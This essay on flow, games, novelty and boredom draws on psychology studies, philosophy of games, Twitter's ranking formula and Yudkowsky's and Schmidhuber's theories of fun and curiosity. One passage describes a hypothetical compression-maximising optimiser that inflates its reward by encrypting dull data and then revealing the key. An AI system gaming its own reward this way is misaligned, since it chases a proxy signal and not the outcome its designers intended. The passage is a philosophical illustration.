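Excitement can also fail as a guide when people don't feel it. People who are depressed often can't get excited about anything, so asking what excites them gives them no answer when they most need one, and they may conclude that nothing is worth doing. People who prefer calm may miss what would suit them best if they wait for a thrill. Some of the things that matter most, such as sitting with a dying parent, are rarely exciting, and that is not a reason to avoid them.

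Some of these mistakes are easy to reduce. Before Priya applies to be a vet, she could spend a fortnight in a surgery and see whether the afternoons bore her once the novelty of the animals has worn off.

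## Engagement: flow, challenge and games

After a fortnight in the surgery, Priya would also know whether the work absorbs her, which she couldn't tell from her excitement beforehand. Engagement is absorbed, effortful involvement in an activity, whether or not it feels pleasant at the time. The watchmaker doesn't notice the afternoon passing while he works on a repair, though he might have to stop and think if somebody asked whether he was happy. Engagement suits Mill's advice because an engaged person is thinking about the activity rather than his own happiness.

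### Flow and how it differs from pleasure

In the 1970s the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi interviewed climbers, dancers, artists and surgeons about why they put so much into what they did. They described a similar experience, which he called flow: full absorption in a task whose difficulty matches one's skill. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) list nine features of flow in *Antecedents and outcomes of work-related flow*. A climber in flow concentrates completely, moves without deliberating, forgets herself, feels in control, loses track of time and finds the climb worth doing for its own sake. She also has a clear goal, sees at once whether each move has worked, and finds the climb neither too easy nor too hard. Some researchers think the clear goal, the immediate feedback and the match between difficulty and skill are causes of flow rather than parts of it.

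Csikszentmihalyi's explanation was that attention is limited. On an easy wall, the climber has attention to spare and starts thinking about dinner. On a wall far too hard for her, she thinks about falling. On a wall that matches her skill, the climb takes up all her attention and leaves none for wondering whether she is having a good time. *From happiness to meaning*, a review of research in positive psychology, supports the idea that the balance of challenge and skill is the main condition for flow. Effort may matter too. *Disentangling the effects of task difficulty and effort on flow experience* (2025) reports an experiment in which people's reported flow followed their effort, as judged by their reaction times. However, a brain response that the researchers used as a sign of flow did not follow effort.

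People in flow may feel little happiness if they have no attention left for asking how things are going. Engeser and Baumann (2014), in *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*, point out that people may feel no joy during flow but often express it when the activity ends or when they remember it. A hedonist can value flow for that later pleasure, but someone who thinks engagement is good in itself has to say that an absorbing afternoon was worth something even if the pleasure never came.

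### Signals at random moments

People remember their feelings badly, so Csikszentmihalyi's laboratory in Chicago used experience sampling. Participants carried a pager that beeped at random moments during the day, and each time they wrote down what they were doing and how they felt. *Finding Flow*, an article from the laboratory, mentions 70,000 pages of these reports from about 2,300 people. Participants were often in flow during favourite activities such as gardening, bowling or cooking, and surprisingly often at work, but very rarely while watching television.

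In the best-known of these studies, published in 1989, Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre followed 78 adult workers for a week. Almost everything people reported depended more on whether they were in flow than on whether they were at work or at leisure. Most of the flow came at work. Csikszentmihalyi later reported that people were in flow in 54% of working moments and 18% of leisure moments. Yet they were more likely to wish they were doing something else when they were at work. Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre suggested that people judge work by its reputation instead of by how it feels, and that they are bad at organising their free time.

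This "paradox of work" is weaker than it sounds, because the 1989 study didn't measure flow. As Engeser and Baumann explain, it counted people as being in flow whenever they rated both the challenge and their own skill above their personal averages for the week. If the two ratings had varied independently, and each had been above average half the time, a quarter of each person's moments would have counted as flow, even if that person had never been absorbed in anything. Work is usually more challenging than leisure, so it was almost bound to score higher on this measure.

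Engeser and Baumann measured flow directly, with ten questions about things such as concentration, control and the passing of time. They prompted 100 German employees seven times a day for a week and received 4,504 complete answers. The table gives average scores for some of the activities, on scales from 1 to 7. "Strain" combines feeling stressed, annoyed, nervous and worried.

| Activity | Flow | Happiness | Strain |
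|---|---|---|---|
| Creative hobbies | 5.72 | 5.68 | 2.25 |
| Planning and organising at work | 5.53 | 4.96 | 2.79 |
| Sport | 5.52 | 5.67 | 2.66 |
| All work | 5.28 | 4.92 | 3.01 |
| Time with friends and loved ones | 4.95 | 5.46 | 2.49 |
| Housework | 4.93 | 4.89 | 3.04 |
| Television, films and music | 4.35 | 5.21 | 2.38 |
| Waiting | 3.61 | 4.54 | 3.36 |

Work still produced much more flow than passive leisure, but only slightly more than active leisure, which averaged 5.20. People were also happier and less strained in their free time, so it makes sense that they wanted it. Gardening, painting and making music scored best on nearly every measure, though only 87 of the answers involved these hobbies.

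The middle rows count against making flow the whole aim. A person who cared only about flow would leave dinner with friends to draw up a work schedule. Almost nobody thinks that is the better way to spend an evening, and the people in the study were clearly happier with their friends.

Flow and happiness were loosely correlated from moment to moment (0.31), so differences in one account for about a tenth of the differences in the other. Flow was more closely correlated (0.59) with feeling energetic, elated and motivated, which is nearer to excitement. The true link between flow and happiness could be stronger or weaker than 0.31, because people absorbed in an activity have to break off when the signal comes to report how they feel.

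Engeser and Baumann also expected that flow at work would make people happier in their next activity, but they found no sign of this after accounting for how happy people had already been. This doesn't rule out a later effect. The signals were about two hours apart, long enough for a traffic jam to spoil a good mood, and fewer than 150 answers came from people who had just moved from work to leisure. Still, anyone who recommends flow because it leads to happiness later should know that this fairly direct attempt to detect the effect failed.

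### Are absorbed people better off?

Martin Seligman, an American psychologist, proposed that people can seek happiness through pleasure, engagement or meaning, where meaning comes from serving something larger than oneself. *Orientations to happiness and life satisfaction* (Peterson, Park and Seligman, 2005) reports an online survey that asked 845 adults which of these they pursued. Each separately predicted life satisfaction, and people who scored low on all three were especially dissatisfied. Engagement and meaning predicted satisfaction better than pleasure did.

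Schueller and Seligman (2010) describe the theory as holding that a full life needs pleasure, engagement and meaning. The survey shows that people who score higher on engagement tend to be more satisfied than others who pursue pleasure and meaning to the same degree. This doesn't establish that a full life needs all three, since plenty of satisfied people could still have hardly any engagement. Satisfaction may also raise engagement scores, rather than the reverse. One of the statements used to measure engagement was "Regardless of what I am doing, time passes very quickly", and time passes slowly for people who are miserable.

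The larger studies share this weakness. Liu and colleagues combined 113 studies of flow at work, with 60,110 participants in total. Flow was associated with better performance and greater well-being, and most strongly with what employees did for themselves, such as taking the initiative in changing how they worked (a correlation of 0.55). They conclude that flow is worth pursuing in the long run, despite side effects such as taking more risks. But researchers who study work usually define flow as absorption, enjoyment and motivation by the work itself, and a typical statement in their questionnaires is "My work gives me a good feeling." People who agree with that will nearly always report higher well-being, whether or not absorption contributes to it.

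Performance is a better test, because a score in a game doesn't depend on how people describe their feelings. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between flow states and performance* pooled 22 studies of sports and games and found a correlation of 0.31. In the published version, Harris, Allen and colleagues (2021) add that the evidence can't determine whether flow improves performance or the reverse. Plausibly, people become absorbed because they are doing well.

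Engagement usually accompanies a life that is going well and probably helps to some extent, so it is a decent sign for Priya to look for. Correlations can't settle whether engagement is good in itself, and the philosophers who have addressed that question have mostly argued about games.

### Better work instead of no work

Yudkowsky came to the subject through the familiar prediction that machines will one day do all the work and people will have wonderful computer games to keep them from being bored. He noticed that computer games contain tasks that take effort. If effort is bad, somebody will write a program to play the hard parts for you. It would then be simpler to make the game easy in the first place, and the process ends with people staring forever at a screen that says "YOU WIN".

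His alternative, "High Challenge", is to replace low-quality work with high-quality work. Games are a kind of artificial work, so it seems wasteful to abolish real work and then create a substitute. He thinks a very long life needs goals that are good to pursue, not just to achieve, because a person will eventually finish anything that can be finished. He again quotes Ferriss's question about what would excite you, this time to support games that are "fun to play and not just to win".

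Some goals matter more than the fun of pursuing them. Yudkowsky imagines that you have worked for twenty years on a cure for cancer, learning a great deal and making friends along the way, when an alien offers you the cure for thirty dollars. He says you should take it, because the suffering of a single patient outweighs any fun you might have had in solving the problem.

It can be hard to tell which work is low-quality. In *Fun Theory in EverQuest*, a former player of that online game applies High Challenge to the changes its successors made. EverQuest involved long journeys, tedious waits for rare items and the loss of hours of progress when a character died. World of Warcraft, a later rival, removed much of this, and he thinks it threw the baby out with the bathwater. The chores had given players reasons to need each other. He had chosen to play a necromancer, a character who could manage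 alone, in order to advance faster, and he came to wish he had been a cleric, who is practically useless outside a group. Some of this is nostalgia, as he admits, but it is a fair warning to anyone who plans to clear the drudgery out of other people's lives. (Alicorn's reply to Yudkowsky raises the opposite worry, about people who never asked for a challenge.)

The cancer example raises a deeper difficulty. Yudkowsky wants real challenges, with something at stake, but once machines are capable enough, they should do anything that really needs doing. The more important a goal is, the stronger the case for not leaving it to people who are pursuing it for fun. One of his readers concluded that we might as well separate the journey from the goal. If a goal were important, the reader said, he could ask an AI to see to it while he did "fun journey stuff" such as baking fruitcakes.

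### The Grasshopper's utopia

Bernard Suits, a philosopher who taught in Canada, had taken the same idea to its conclusion thirty years earlier. The hero of his book *The Grasshopper* (1978) is the idle insect from Aesop's fable, who refuses to store food for the winter and dies defending a life of play.

Suits first had to define what a game is, which Ludwig Wittgenstein had suggested could not be done. In Suits's short definition, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts, which golf illustrates.

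- **A goal that can be described without mentioning the game.** The ball ends up in the hole.
- **Limited means.** The player may move the ball only by hitting it with a club.
- **Rules that forbid more efficient means.** She can't carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in.
- **An attitude.** She accepts these rules because they make the activity possible, and not because a policeman is watching or because clubs are the best way to move a ball.

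One of Yudkowsky's readers came across the third part after months of writing scripts to play an online game for him. He noted that an extraordinarily efficient way of doing something is called an invention in the real world but cheating in a game.

Suits then imagined a world in which machines supply every material need on request, nobody has any psychological troubles, and people have discovered everything there is to know. There would be no work, no charity and no science. He thought there would be no art either, because art depends on human hopes and frustrations. One of his characters, John Striver, tires of idleness and decides to build a house. He could have had one by asking, so he is choosing inefficient means for the sake of using them, which makes his carpentry a game. William Seeker, who does research although the answers are on file, is in the same position. Suits concluded that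 game-playing is what would be left when every need had been met, and that it is therefore what we work for and the ideal of existence.

The argument moves rather quickly from "nothing else would be left" to "this is the ideal". Two people could still enjoy watching the sea together in Suits's utopia, and they wouldn't be overcoming any obstacles. Striver may not be playing a game either. Perhaps he wants a house that he built himself, which no machine can give him. Similarly, a machine could write your sister a better letter than you could, but it wouldn't be a letter from you. Many human activities have goals that depend on who does them, and these activities would survive in a world of perfect machines without becoming games.

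Suits had doubts of his own. The Grasshopper has a recurring dream in which everyone is playing a game while believing they are going about ordinary business. When he convinces them of this, they vanish. Striver might stop building his house if he learned that it made no difference to anyone.

### A string of good games

Yudkowsky shares this doubt. In his post on "Emotional Involvement", he writes that video games have brought him to tears but never moved him as much as helping one real person, because nothing in a game has long-term consequences once it ends. A life of excellent games, even difficult and varied ones, would be a series of disconnected episodes. The tennis player who forgets every final is an extreme case, since nothing carries over from one match to the next.

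He explains this by evolution. Our strongest emotions attach to events that greatly affected our ancestors' chances of leaving descendants, such as falling in love, having a child or being chased by a tiger. Some of these events are not worth keeping, but if the future removes them and puts nothing in their place, life will gradually become less moving. So he suggests that our descendants may need new emotions. They should first work out what the major events of a good long life would be, and then attach feelings to those events in proportion to their lasting importance. He warns against starting with what is easy or frequent and making people care about that. His example is making isolated video games artificially more moving, and he thinks anyone who does this has given up on a good life and is only maximising happiness.

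Engeser and Baumann's study of employees offers weak support for this. The employees felt they had more at stake at work than in active leisure (3.07 against 1.73 on the seven-point scale), which could explain why they experienced slightly more flow at work. But higher stakes also went with less happiness, so the employees might not want the stakes raised.

Yudkowsky's description fits solitary games with an ending better than it fits most games people care about. Several readers told him that online worlds are still there when you switch off the machine, and one was still brooding over bad decisions in strategy games he had recorded many years before. Chess players have careers, rivals and friends they met at tournaments, all of which carry over from one game to the next even though the positions on the board don't. A string of games is inadequate mainly because the games are disconnected,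 and a life of disconnected useful tasks would have some of the same fault, as an agency nurse who never sees a patient twice may feel.

### Why difficulty might be good in itself

Suits defined games but didn't really explain why playing them is good. The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka tried to explain it in "Games and the Good" (2006) by comparing achievement with knowledge. Knowing a law of physics seems better than knowing how many blades of grass are on a lawn, because the law explains and organises many other facts. Similarly, Hurka thought, achieving a goal is better when it organises many other goals. A chess player moves a knight to force a pawn forward, which opens a line for her rook, which lets her attack the king. Noughts and crosses has the same structure, but it is only one or two steps deep. Difficult activities tend to have more of this structure, so on Hurka's view their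 difficulty is a sign of something valuable in them.

Games are the clearest examples of activities that can be valuable for the process alone, because their goals are worth nothing in themselves. A ball in a hole doesn't make the world better, so if playing golf well is good, its value must lie in the process. Hurka contrasted this with Aristotle's view that an activity aimed at a further product gets its value from that product.

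In *Achievement* (2015), the American philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement is a difficult process that competently leads to a product, and that a process is difficult if it takes a lot of intense effort. To act competently, the person must understand well enough how her actions bring about the product, which rules out luck. Bradford also holds that it is good in itself to exercise our characteristic human capacities well, including the will as well as reason. Effort exercises the will, so difficult things are worth doing partly because they are difficult. This can explain the value of digging a long trench by hand, even though it has little of the structure that Hurka admires.

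The obvious objection is that pointless difficulty has no value. If effort is good, it seems that a clerk should type her emails with her elbows. Hurka can answer this more easily, because typing with her elbows adds strain but hardly any new structure. Bradford can accept that the email is an achievement of a sort, and say that the clerk could get far more value by putting the same effort into learning the piano. Counting the email as an achievement is less absurd than it first appears, since people admire someone who rows across an ocean even though there are faster ways to cross.

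Bradford's view has more trouble with skill. A concert violinist plays easily what a student struggles to play, but we don't think the student's performance is the greater achievement. Counting the violinist's decades of practice as part of the effort would still imply that a gifted player who needed less practice has achieved less. It seems more natural to say that effort matters because doing something well usually requires it. If so, a machine that made everyone a fine violinist overnight would take away less than Bradford supposes, though people would have no music left to strive for.

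Someone who thinks difficulty has value in itself can consistently buy the cancer cure from the alien, because they can also think that a great deal of suffering outweighs that value. The argument does support the idea that people may lose something when a task becomes easier, if nothing urgent is at stake.

### Absorbed in what?

A harder test for engagement is an activity that absorbs people completely and does nothing else for them. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing slot-machine gamblers in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). Many told her they no longer played to win but to stay in "the machine zone", where they lost track of time, money and other people. Some found jackpots irritating because they interrupted play.

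This differs from flow, because a slot machine requires no skill and the player never improves. But the gamblers still concentrate, lose self-consciousness and have a distorted sense of time, and they want the experience for its own sake. If absorption were what mattered, they would have a great deal of what matters. Adding skill doesn't remove the problem. Csikszentmihalyi quoted a young thief who said he'd gladly give up burglary if somebody showed him anything as much fun as stealing jewellery from a house without waking the owners. Flow made the burglaries better for the thief, at least while they lasted, but didn't benefit the people he stole from.

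In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), the American philosopher Susan Wolf argues that a life has meaning when a person is gripped by things worth being gripped by and engages with them in a positive way. Both conditions are necessary. A woman who runs a good charity but feels nothing for it lacks meaning, and so does a man who is absorbed in copying out *War and Peace* by hand. Wolf treats meaning as separate from happiness and morality, so she can accept that the copyist is happy and harms nobody.

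In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever. In 1970 the philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that they had mercifully given him a substance that made him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would give Sisyphus's life all the meaning a life can have. Susan Wolf thinks Sisyphus would be better off in one way but would still be wasting his time, and that there is something sad about his being too drugged to notice. Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* has a modern equivalent in Peer, a man living as software who rewrites his own desires, so that for long periods he wants nothing more than to make table legs on a lathe. He is skilled, absorbed and content, and he will be just as content collecting butterflies after he rewrites his desires again.

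Critics of Wolf's view ask who decides what is worthy. She admits that she has no general theory of worth, and that the history of such judgments is full of snobbery. Lacking such a theory is a serious problem for someone planning a society, who would have to rank chess, gardening and stamp collecting. It matters less for a person choosing how to live, because most people can identify things in their own lives that absorb them but that they wouldn't defend to a friend.

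Hurka and Bradford complicate Wolf's condition, because if difficulty is valuable, a hard enough game can be a worthy object in its own right. Chess would then count as worthy, but a slot machine would not. Peer's table legs fall somewhere in between, since the first hundred took skill but the next hundred thousand probably don't. The most troubling thing about Peer, though, is that nothing he could learn about table legs would persuade him to stop.

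### Keeping score

Games absorb people partly because their goals are clear. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) that players often take up a goal for the sake of the struggle. Somebody playing a board game with her family tries hard to win, but she doesn't much care about having won, and she drops the goal when the game ends. Ordinary life offers few goals this clear, so it can be a relief to have one for an evening.

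The danger comes from wanting the same clarity outside games. Nguyen calls the result "value capture". A person whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and she starts basing her decisions on that number. Someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up pacing the kitchen at midnight to reach 10,000 steps. A scholar who went into philosophy to understand things starts choosing topics by how often other scholars will cite her work on them.

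The EverQuest player shows how tempting this is. He wants real life to be more like the game, and says that "experience", the points that measure a player's progress, is exactly what humans love. He praises a company that tied bonuses to three simple measures and updated them monthly. He also wishes his own life had something like experience points, and inserts a chart of his blog's rising readership. He is at least half joking about the blog, but a writer who is guided by that chart will soon write whatever increases readership.

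A player can safely give herself up to a crude goal because it stops mattering when the game is over, so the complaint that nothing carries over from a game also describes an advantage. If the descendants Yudkowsky imagines attach strong emotions to events with lasting consequences, they will have to choose those events far more carefully than anyone chooses the rules of a game.

Social media companies have carried out something like an experiment in this, with a number they call engagement. It counts clicks, likes, replies and shares. In 2023 Twitter published part of the code that decided which posts to show people. The program estimated the probability of each reaction to a post, multiplied it by a weight, and added up the results:

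score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. Suppose a photograph of a friend's new baby has a 20% chance of getting a like from you and a 1% chance of getting a reply. Counting only likes and replies, it scores 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235. An infuriating remark about politics with a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.675 = 0.695, so you see the remark before the photograph.

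Smitha Milli and colleagues tested the effects of this sort of ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; journal version 2025). In February 2023 they showed about 800 Twitter users posts from two versions of their own feeds, one ranked by the company's algorithm and the other with the newest posts first. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the opposing side, compared with 38%. Readers said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. Users said they slightly preferred to see the algorithm's choices overall, but not its choices of political posts.

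Maximising engagement therefore gave people more of one kind of post than they wanted, because they reacted to it, but it didn't give them a feed they hated. The study compared posts rather than following people over time, so it doesn't show whether the ranking made anyone's life worse. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted. That reduced the anger, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

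The engagement that Twitter measured has little to do with absorption. Someone who spends an hour reading a long article and then thinks about it has contributed one click, while someone who types a ten-second insult to a stranger while half watching television has contributed a reply. But measuring absorption accurately wouldn't make it safe to maximise, because a company that cared about nothing else would have every reason to build its customers something like a slot machine.

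## Novelty, learning and boredom

A slot machine can absorb someone for eight hours without teaching her anything. Yudkowsky considers that a serious fault in any way of spending a long life. In *Complex Novelty* (December 2008), he argues this using a character named Peer, who has carved 162,329 table legs and looks forward to reaching 200,000. Before that, Peer wrote over 300 comic operas, proved new results in group theory (the mathematics of symmetry) and studied the brain for sixty-seven years, until he was satisfied that he understood consciousness. A program he calls his exoself gives him a new vocation at random intervals.

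Yudkowsky found this "utterly horrifying". He could imagine carving one table leg if he would learn something non-obvious from it. But Peer learns nothing new from his 162,329th leg, and Yudkowsky thinks a mind that changes so little is "scarcely experiencing time". Someone willing to rewire himself to love carving table legs might as well rewire himself to love noughts and crosses.

Yudkowsky himself proposes that an activity stays fun while it teaches you something that your earlier insights don't already cover. This is a stricter test than newness. Peer could carve each leg from a different tree, and every leg would be new, but he would soon have nothing left to learn from the next one. A first Rubik's Cube passes the test because its lessons apply well beyond the cube. It teaches you that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave nearly all the others in place, and that some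 positions are impossible to reach. Yudkowsky learned the second lesson after months of work on a cube that somebody had taken apart and put back together wrongly. He writes that learning "is fun, but it uses up fun." For example, a bigger cube has less to teach someone who already knows these things.

Several readers defended carving table legs. One imagined that Peer has a complete theory of table legs until the 89,402nd, when he finds something crawling in the wood and has to revise it. The physical world can always surprise us, but at an hour a leg, Peer would have carved day and night for ten years to get one surprise, and it would give him more reason to study insects than to keep carving. Another reader asked whether Yudkowsky wouldn't make even four legs, so that he could have a table. People like making things, and they shouldn't have to justify every hour by what it teaches them.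 This is a fair reason to carve the first four legs, but not to carve thousands more.

### Fun as bits saved

Yudkowsky doesn't say how to measure what an activity teaches. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had been working on a measure since 1990, as a way to build curious machines. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes a learner that stores everything it has ever observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to store it. Any regularity helps. Someone with a long record of falling apples can replace most of it with Newton's law of gravity and a few corrections. Whenever the learner finds a shorter way to store its past, it gets a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

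r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Here h(≤t+1) is everything the learner has observed so far. The compressor p(t) is the method it used before its latest update, and p(t+1) is the improved method. C is the number of bits needed to store the history with a given method, including the description of the method itself. Both methods have to store the same history, so the learner can't earn a reward just by looking at something simple.

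Schmidhuber (2010) calls this reward "fun" in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*. Suppose a learner sees 1,000 digits, each 0 or 1. The table shows its reward in three cases, using invented but reasonable description sizes.

| What the learner sees | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Fun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known pattern: 1,000 zeros | 20 | 20 | 0 |
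| Pure noise: 1,000 tosses of a fair coin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A learnable pattern: an unfamiliar block of ten digits, 100 times over | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |

The zeros and the coin tosses are both boring, the zeros because the learner already has a short description of them and the coin tosses because no shorter description exists. The repeating block looks like noise at first, but once the learner notices the repetition, it needs only ten bits for the block and about thirty for the instruction to repeat it. If it sees the same digits the next day, its description will start at about 40 bits and get no shorter, so the digits will no longer be fun.

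Older measures of information treat the coin tosses differently. Under the definition that the American mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, noise carries as much information as possible, because nobody can predict the next digit. Schmidhuber rejects this as an account of what interests us. A robot should get bored in a dark room, where nothing surprises it, but also in front of a screen of static, where it is always surprised. Learners are interested in learnable novelty, which is something new with a pattern they can pick up.

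The formula also makes "learning uses up fun" exact. If the learner notices half the pattern on Monday, cutting 1,000 bits to 500, and the rest on Tuesday, cutting 500 to 40, it gets 500 bits of fun and then 460, which is still 960 in total. The total fun in a fixed set of data is the number of bits needed at the start minus the number needed at the end, however the learning is spread out. A slower learner therefore gets no more fun from the data, and a learner who misses the pattern gets less.

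Schmidhuber's web page *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* applies this to everyday pleasures. A song you have just heard fifty times is dull because you can predict it, and a song in a completely unfamiliar style may be dull because you can't find the pattern. When he learned to juggle, he kept the balls up for one second, then two, then four, and he saw an idiotic grin on his face in the mirror whenever he improved. On his account, something is beautiful to you if you can describe it briefly, but interesting only while your description is getting shorter, so a face can stay beautiful after it stops being interesting.

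Most of this is anecdote, and Schmidhuber suggested in 2008 that psychologists should test whether people enjoy themselves most when their predictions are improving fastest. Two studies give the general idea some support. Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2012) found that babies of seven and eight months were most likely to look away from a display when the next event was either very predictable or very surprising. Alexandr Ten and colleagues (2021) let adults choose freely among four guessing games, one of which was random and so impossible to learn. Their choices depended partly on how fast they were improving and partly on how often they were right. People seem to like learning, but they also seem to like getting things right, which doesn't follow from the formula.

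People also care about what they learn. In Blain and Rutledge's gambling game, players were happier when the odds turned out to be better than they had thought, although a player who discovers that the odds are worse has learned just as much. Schmidhuber could answer that his theory covers only the reward for learning, which he adds to external rewards such as a hot bath on a cold day. That is sensible, but it means his theory explains only one kind of enjoyment.

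Bits saved would make a poor final value. If the repeating block fills a million digits instead of a thousand, the learner saves about a thousand times as many bits from the same insight. A long enough repeating pattern would therefore be worth more than a poem. Yudkowsky made a sharper version of this objection in 2011. An optimiser designed to maximise compression progress could build a device that encrypts dull data, so that it looks like noise, and then reveals the key. A key of a few hundred bits would turn millions of digits of apparent noise into something simple, and the optimiser could repeat this for ever.

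### Predicting what will be interesting

The formula rewards learning only after it has happened, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to study next. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) therefore define interestingness as the compression progress a learner can expect from more effort. They had self-improving AI in mind, since a system that sets its own tasks has to guess which ones will teach it something. They ask whether past progress on something predicts future progress.

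For any string of digits, we can look for the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps. As that limit rises, shorter but slower programs have time to finish, so the shortest length falls in sudden drops, or breakthroughs. A learner that has searched up to a certain limit knows when the last breakthrough came, but not whether another will follow.

The answer depends on where the string came from, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider three possibilities. A monkey might have typed the string at random. A monkey might have typed a program at random, and the program printed the string. Or the monkey typed a program and the chance of getting the string also falls with the time the program takes to run. In the first two cases they prove that the probability of another breakthrough is roughly

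2^−s

where s is the stagnation length, the distance the search has gone since the last one. Every extra unit of stagnation halves the chance, so ten units reduce it about a thousandfold. The formula is approximate, with a margin that depends on the length of the string, and s measures the complexity of the programs searched, so it doesn't translate into hours. In the third case they expect almost no further progress, because anything slow to find was unlikely to be there.

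A learner can expect much more progress in a world of random programs than in a world of random strings, because strings produced by programs have a hidden structure that random strings almost never have. If the learner could save at most 100 more bits, a further breakthrough is about 99 times as likely in the world of programs, and it should save about 50 bits instead of 2. The expected progress is therefore nearly 2,500 times as great.

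These results concern running times that no computer could reach. So Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every short program in three very simple computing systems, about 120 million programs in one, 34 million in another and 2.3 billion in the last. They stopped each program after 100,000 steps. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last breakthrough, the less progress remained on average. The results for the third kind of monkey were not as bad as the theory implied.

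In the theory, how recently the last breakthrough came matters far more than the number or size of earlier ones. For a person, this would mean continuing with the book that taught you something yesterday instead of the one that taught you a great deal last spring. But no people took part, and the output of tiny programs isn't much like biology or the weather. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect subjects like those to keep yielding discoveries that open up new puzzles, so a long record of progress would count for more. A biologist who has learned nothing new about cells for two years shouldn't conclude that there is nothing left to discover about them.

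### Which repetitions should bore us

If people should stop doing whatever has stopped teaching them anything, they should presumably stop breathing. Yudkowsky takes up this difficulty in *In Praise of Boredom*, from January 2009, where he lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities he would least like the future to lose. (He means a disposition to seek variety, which is broader than the unpleasant feeling that Ferriss calls the enemy.)

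He allows two sorts of repetition. One is very low-level. We can't avoid breathing, cell division or the laws of physics, and more interesting activities depend on them. The other is very high-level. A scientist who has changed her beliefs to fit the evidence every day for thirty years shouldn't get bored and start believing whatever she reads on an internet forum, because that single habit leaves room for an immense number of different discoveries. We should look for novelty in the levels between, where playing the same stage of Super Mario Brothers for ever ought to bore us even if the colours change slightly each time.

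Yudkowsky illustrates the high level with a conscious chess computer. Every game seems different to it, so it is content. Then it becomes able to watch its own program and sees that it has always run the same few routines, which score positions, sort the moves and pick the best. He is slightly afraid that fully understanding intelligence would do this to him, so that every new problem would look like one more case of being intelligent. He doesn't expect this to happen, and thinks that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably exempt such things from boredom or stop noticing them.

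Players don't tire of making Mario jump, probably because they no longer have to think about it and can attend to the next platform. Some readers preferred a simpler rule, that nothing bores us if we do it for the sake of something else, as players jump to reach the next platform. The rule works for jumping and breathing, but a man who tightens the same bolt 2,000 times a day does it for his wages and is terribly bored.

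Yudkowsky's levels also have a weakness, because he gives no way to tell where the middle begins. A fifty-year marriage could count as endless repetition or as something stable and high-level that allows great variety within it, and people would probably disagree about which. The distinction is still useful because it explains how somebody can want a life full of new things without wanting a new character, new friends or new values every year.

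### Exploring as a means

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent would not necessarily get bored, even though every agent has to choose between repeating the best thing it knows and trying something that might be better.

Suppose you are visiting a new town and have found a restaurant that you'd give 8 out of 10. Each of the others has a one in ten chance of being a 10 and is otherwise a 5, so a new one scores 5.5 on average, and you can expect to lose 2.5 points tonight by trying it. If it turns out to be a 10, you gain 2 points at every later dinner. With 13 dinners left after tonight, the expected gain is 0.1 × 2 × 13 = 2.6, so trying a new restaurant is worthwhile only if you have at least 13 left. If you find a 10, you should eat there every night until you leave, since nothing can beat it.

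An ideal optimiser would behave like this on a larger scale. Yudkowsky's example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it does a lot of research into better ways of making them. As the research yields less, it does less of it, and then it repeats the best method it has found until the end of time. It never needs anything like human boredom. He suggests that people may similarly become more tolerant of repetition with age because they have less time left to use a discovery.

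People don't eat at the same restaurant every night, however good it is. Yudkowsky's explanation is that evolution made our ancestors want novelty because exploring was useful, and we now want it for its own sake, just as people enjoy sex even when they are using birth control. But the diners' behavior doesn't prove that they value novelty itself, because the restaurant may have stopped feeling like a 10 by the third week, in which case they go elsewhere for the pleasure. To find out, we need a case in which the pleasure never fades.

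Yudkowsky imagines aliens who feel no need for novelty. Once they had found the most thrilling level of any video game, everyone in their civilisation might replay it for ever, while machines without feelings looked for a better one. Unlike the tennis player who forgets every final, they remember the earlier rounds and don't mind repeating them. A hedonist has to admire them, and a desire theorist has no grounds for complaint, since they are getting exactly what they want. Anyone who would still be sorry to see human beings end up like this thinks that variety or learning matters apart from the pleasure it brings.

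Other aliens might get bored more easily than we do. They might look at one day in the life of one human being and see no reason to look at anybody else. Yudkowsky thinks we would find their civilisation chaotic, because they would never play one game long enough to get good at it. He claims that a steady supply of new things to learn is part of what human beings want, and that we can't rely on other minds to want it too. He doesn't claim that either set of aliens has made a mistake in reasoning.

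One commenter argued that boredom is useful to any agent, because an efficient searcher avoids repetition while much remains unexplored. In his view, the paperclip machine stops exploring only because it has nothing useful left to find. He is right about efficient search, but an agent that explores only because exploring is useful will stop when it no longer is, and if the future is long, most of it will come after that point.

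### People who like the same thing again

In the first comment on the post, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether this was "the Eliezer concept of boring, instead of the human concept". He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. He added that when they want something new, such as a car every year or a promotion every two, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn anything from it.

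Some readers replied that lives look more repetitive from a distance than they are. The people Hanson describes don't eat the same meal every night or see the same film every time they go to the cinema, and they would find it unbearable if they had to. Others pointed out that people learn a great deal without calling it learning, as a footballer does when he practises penalties.

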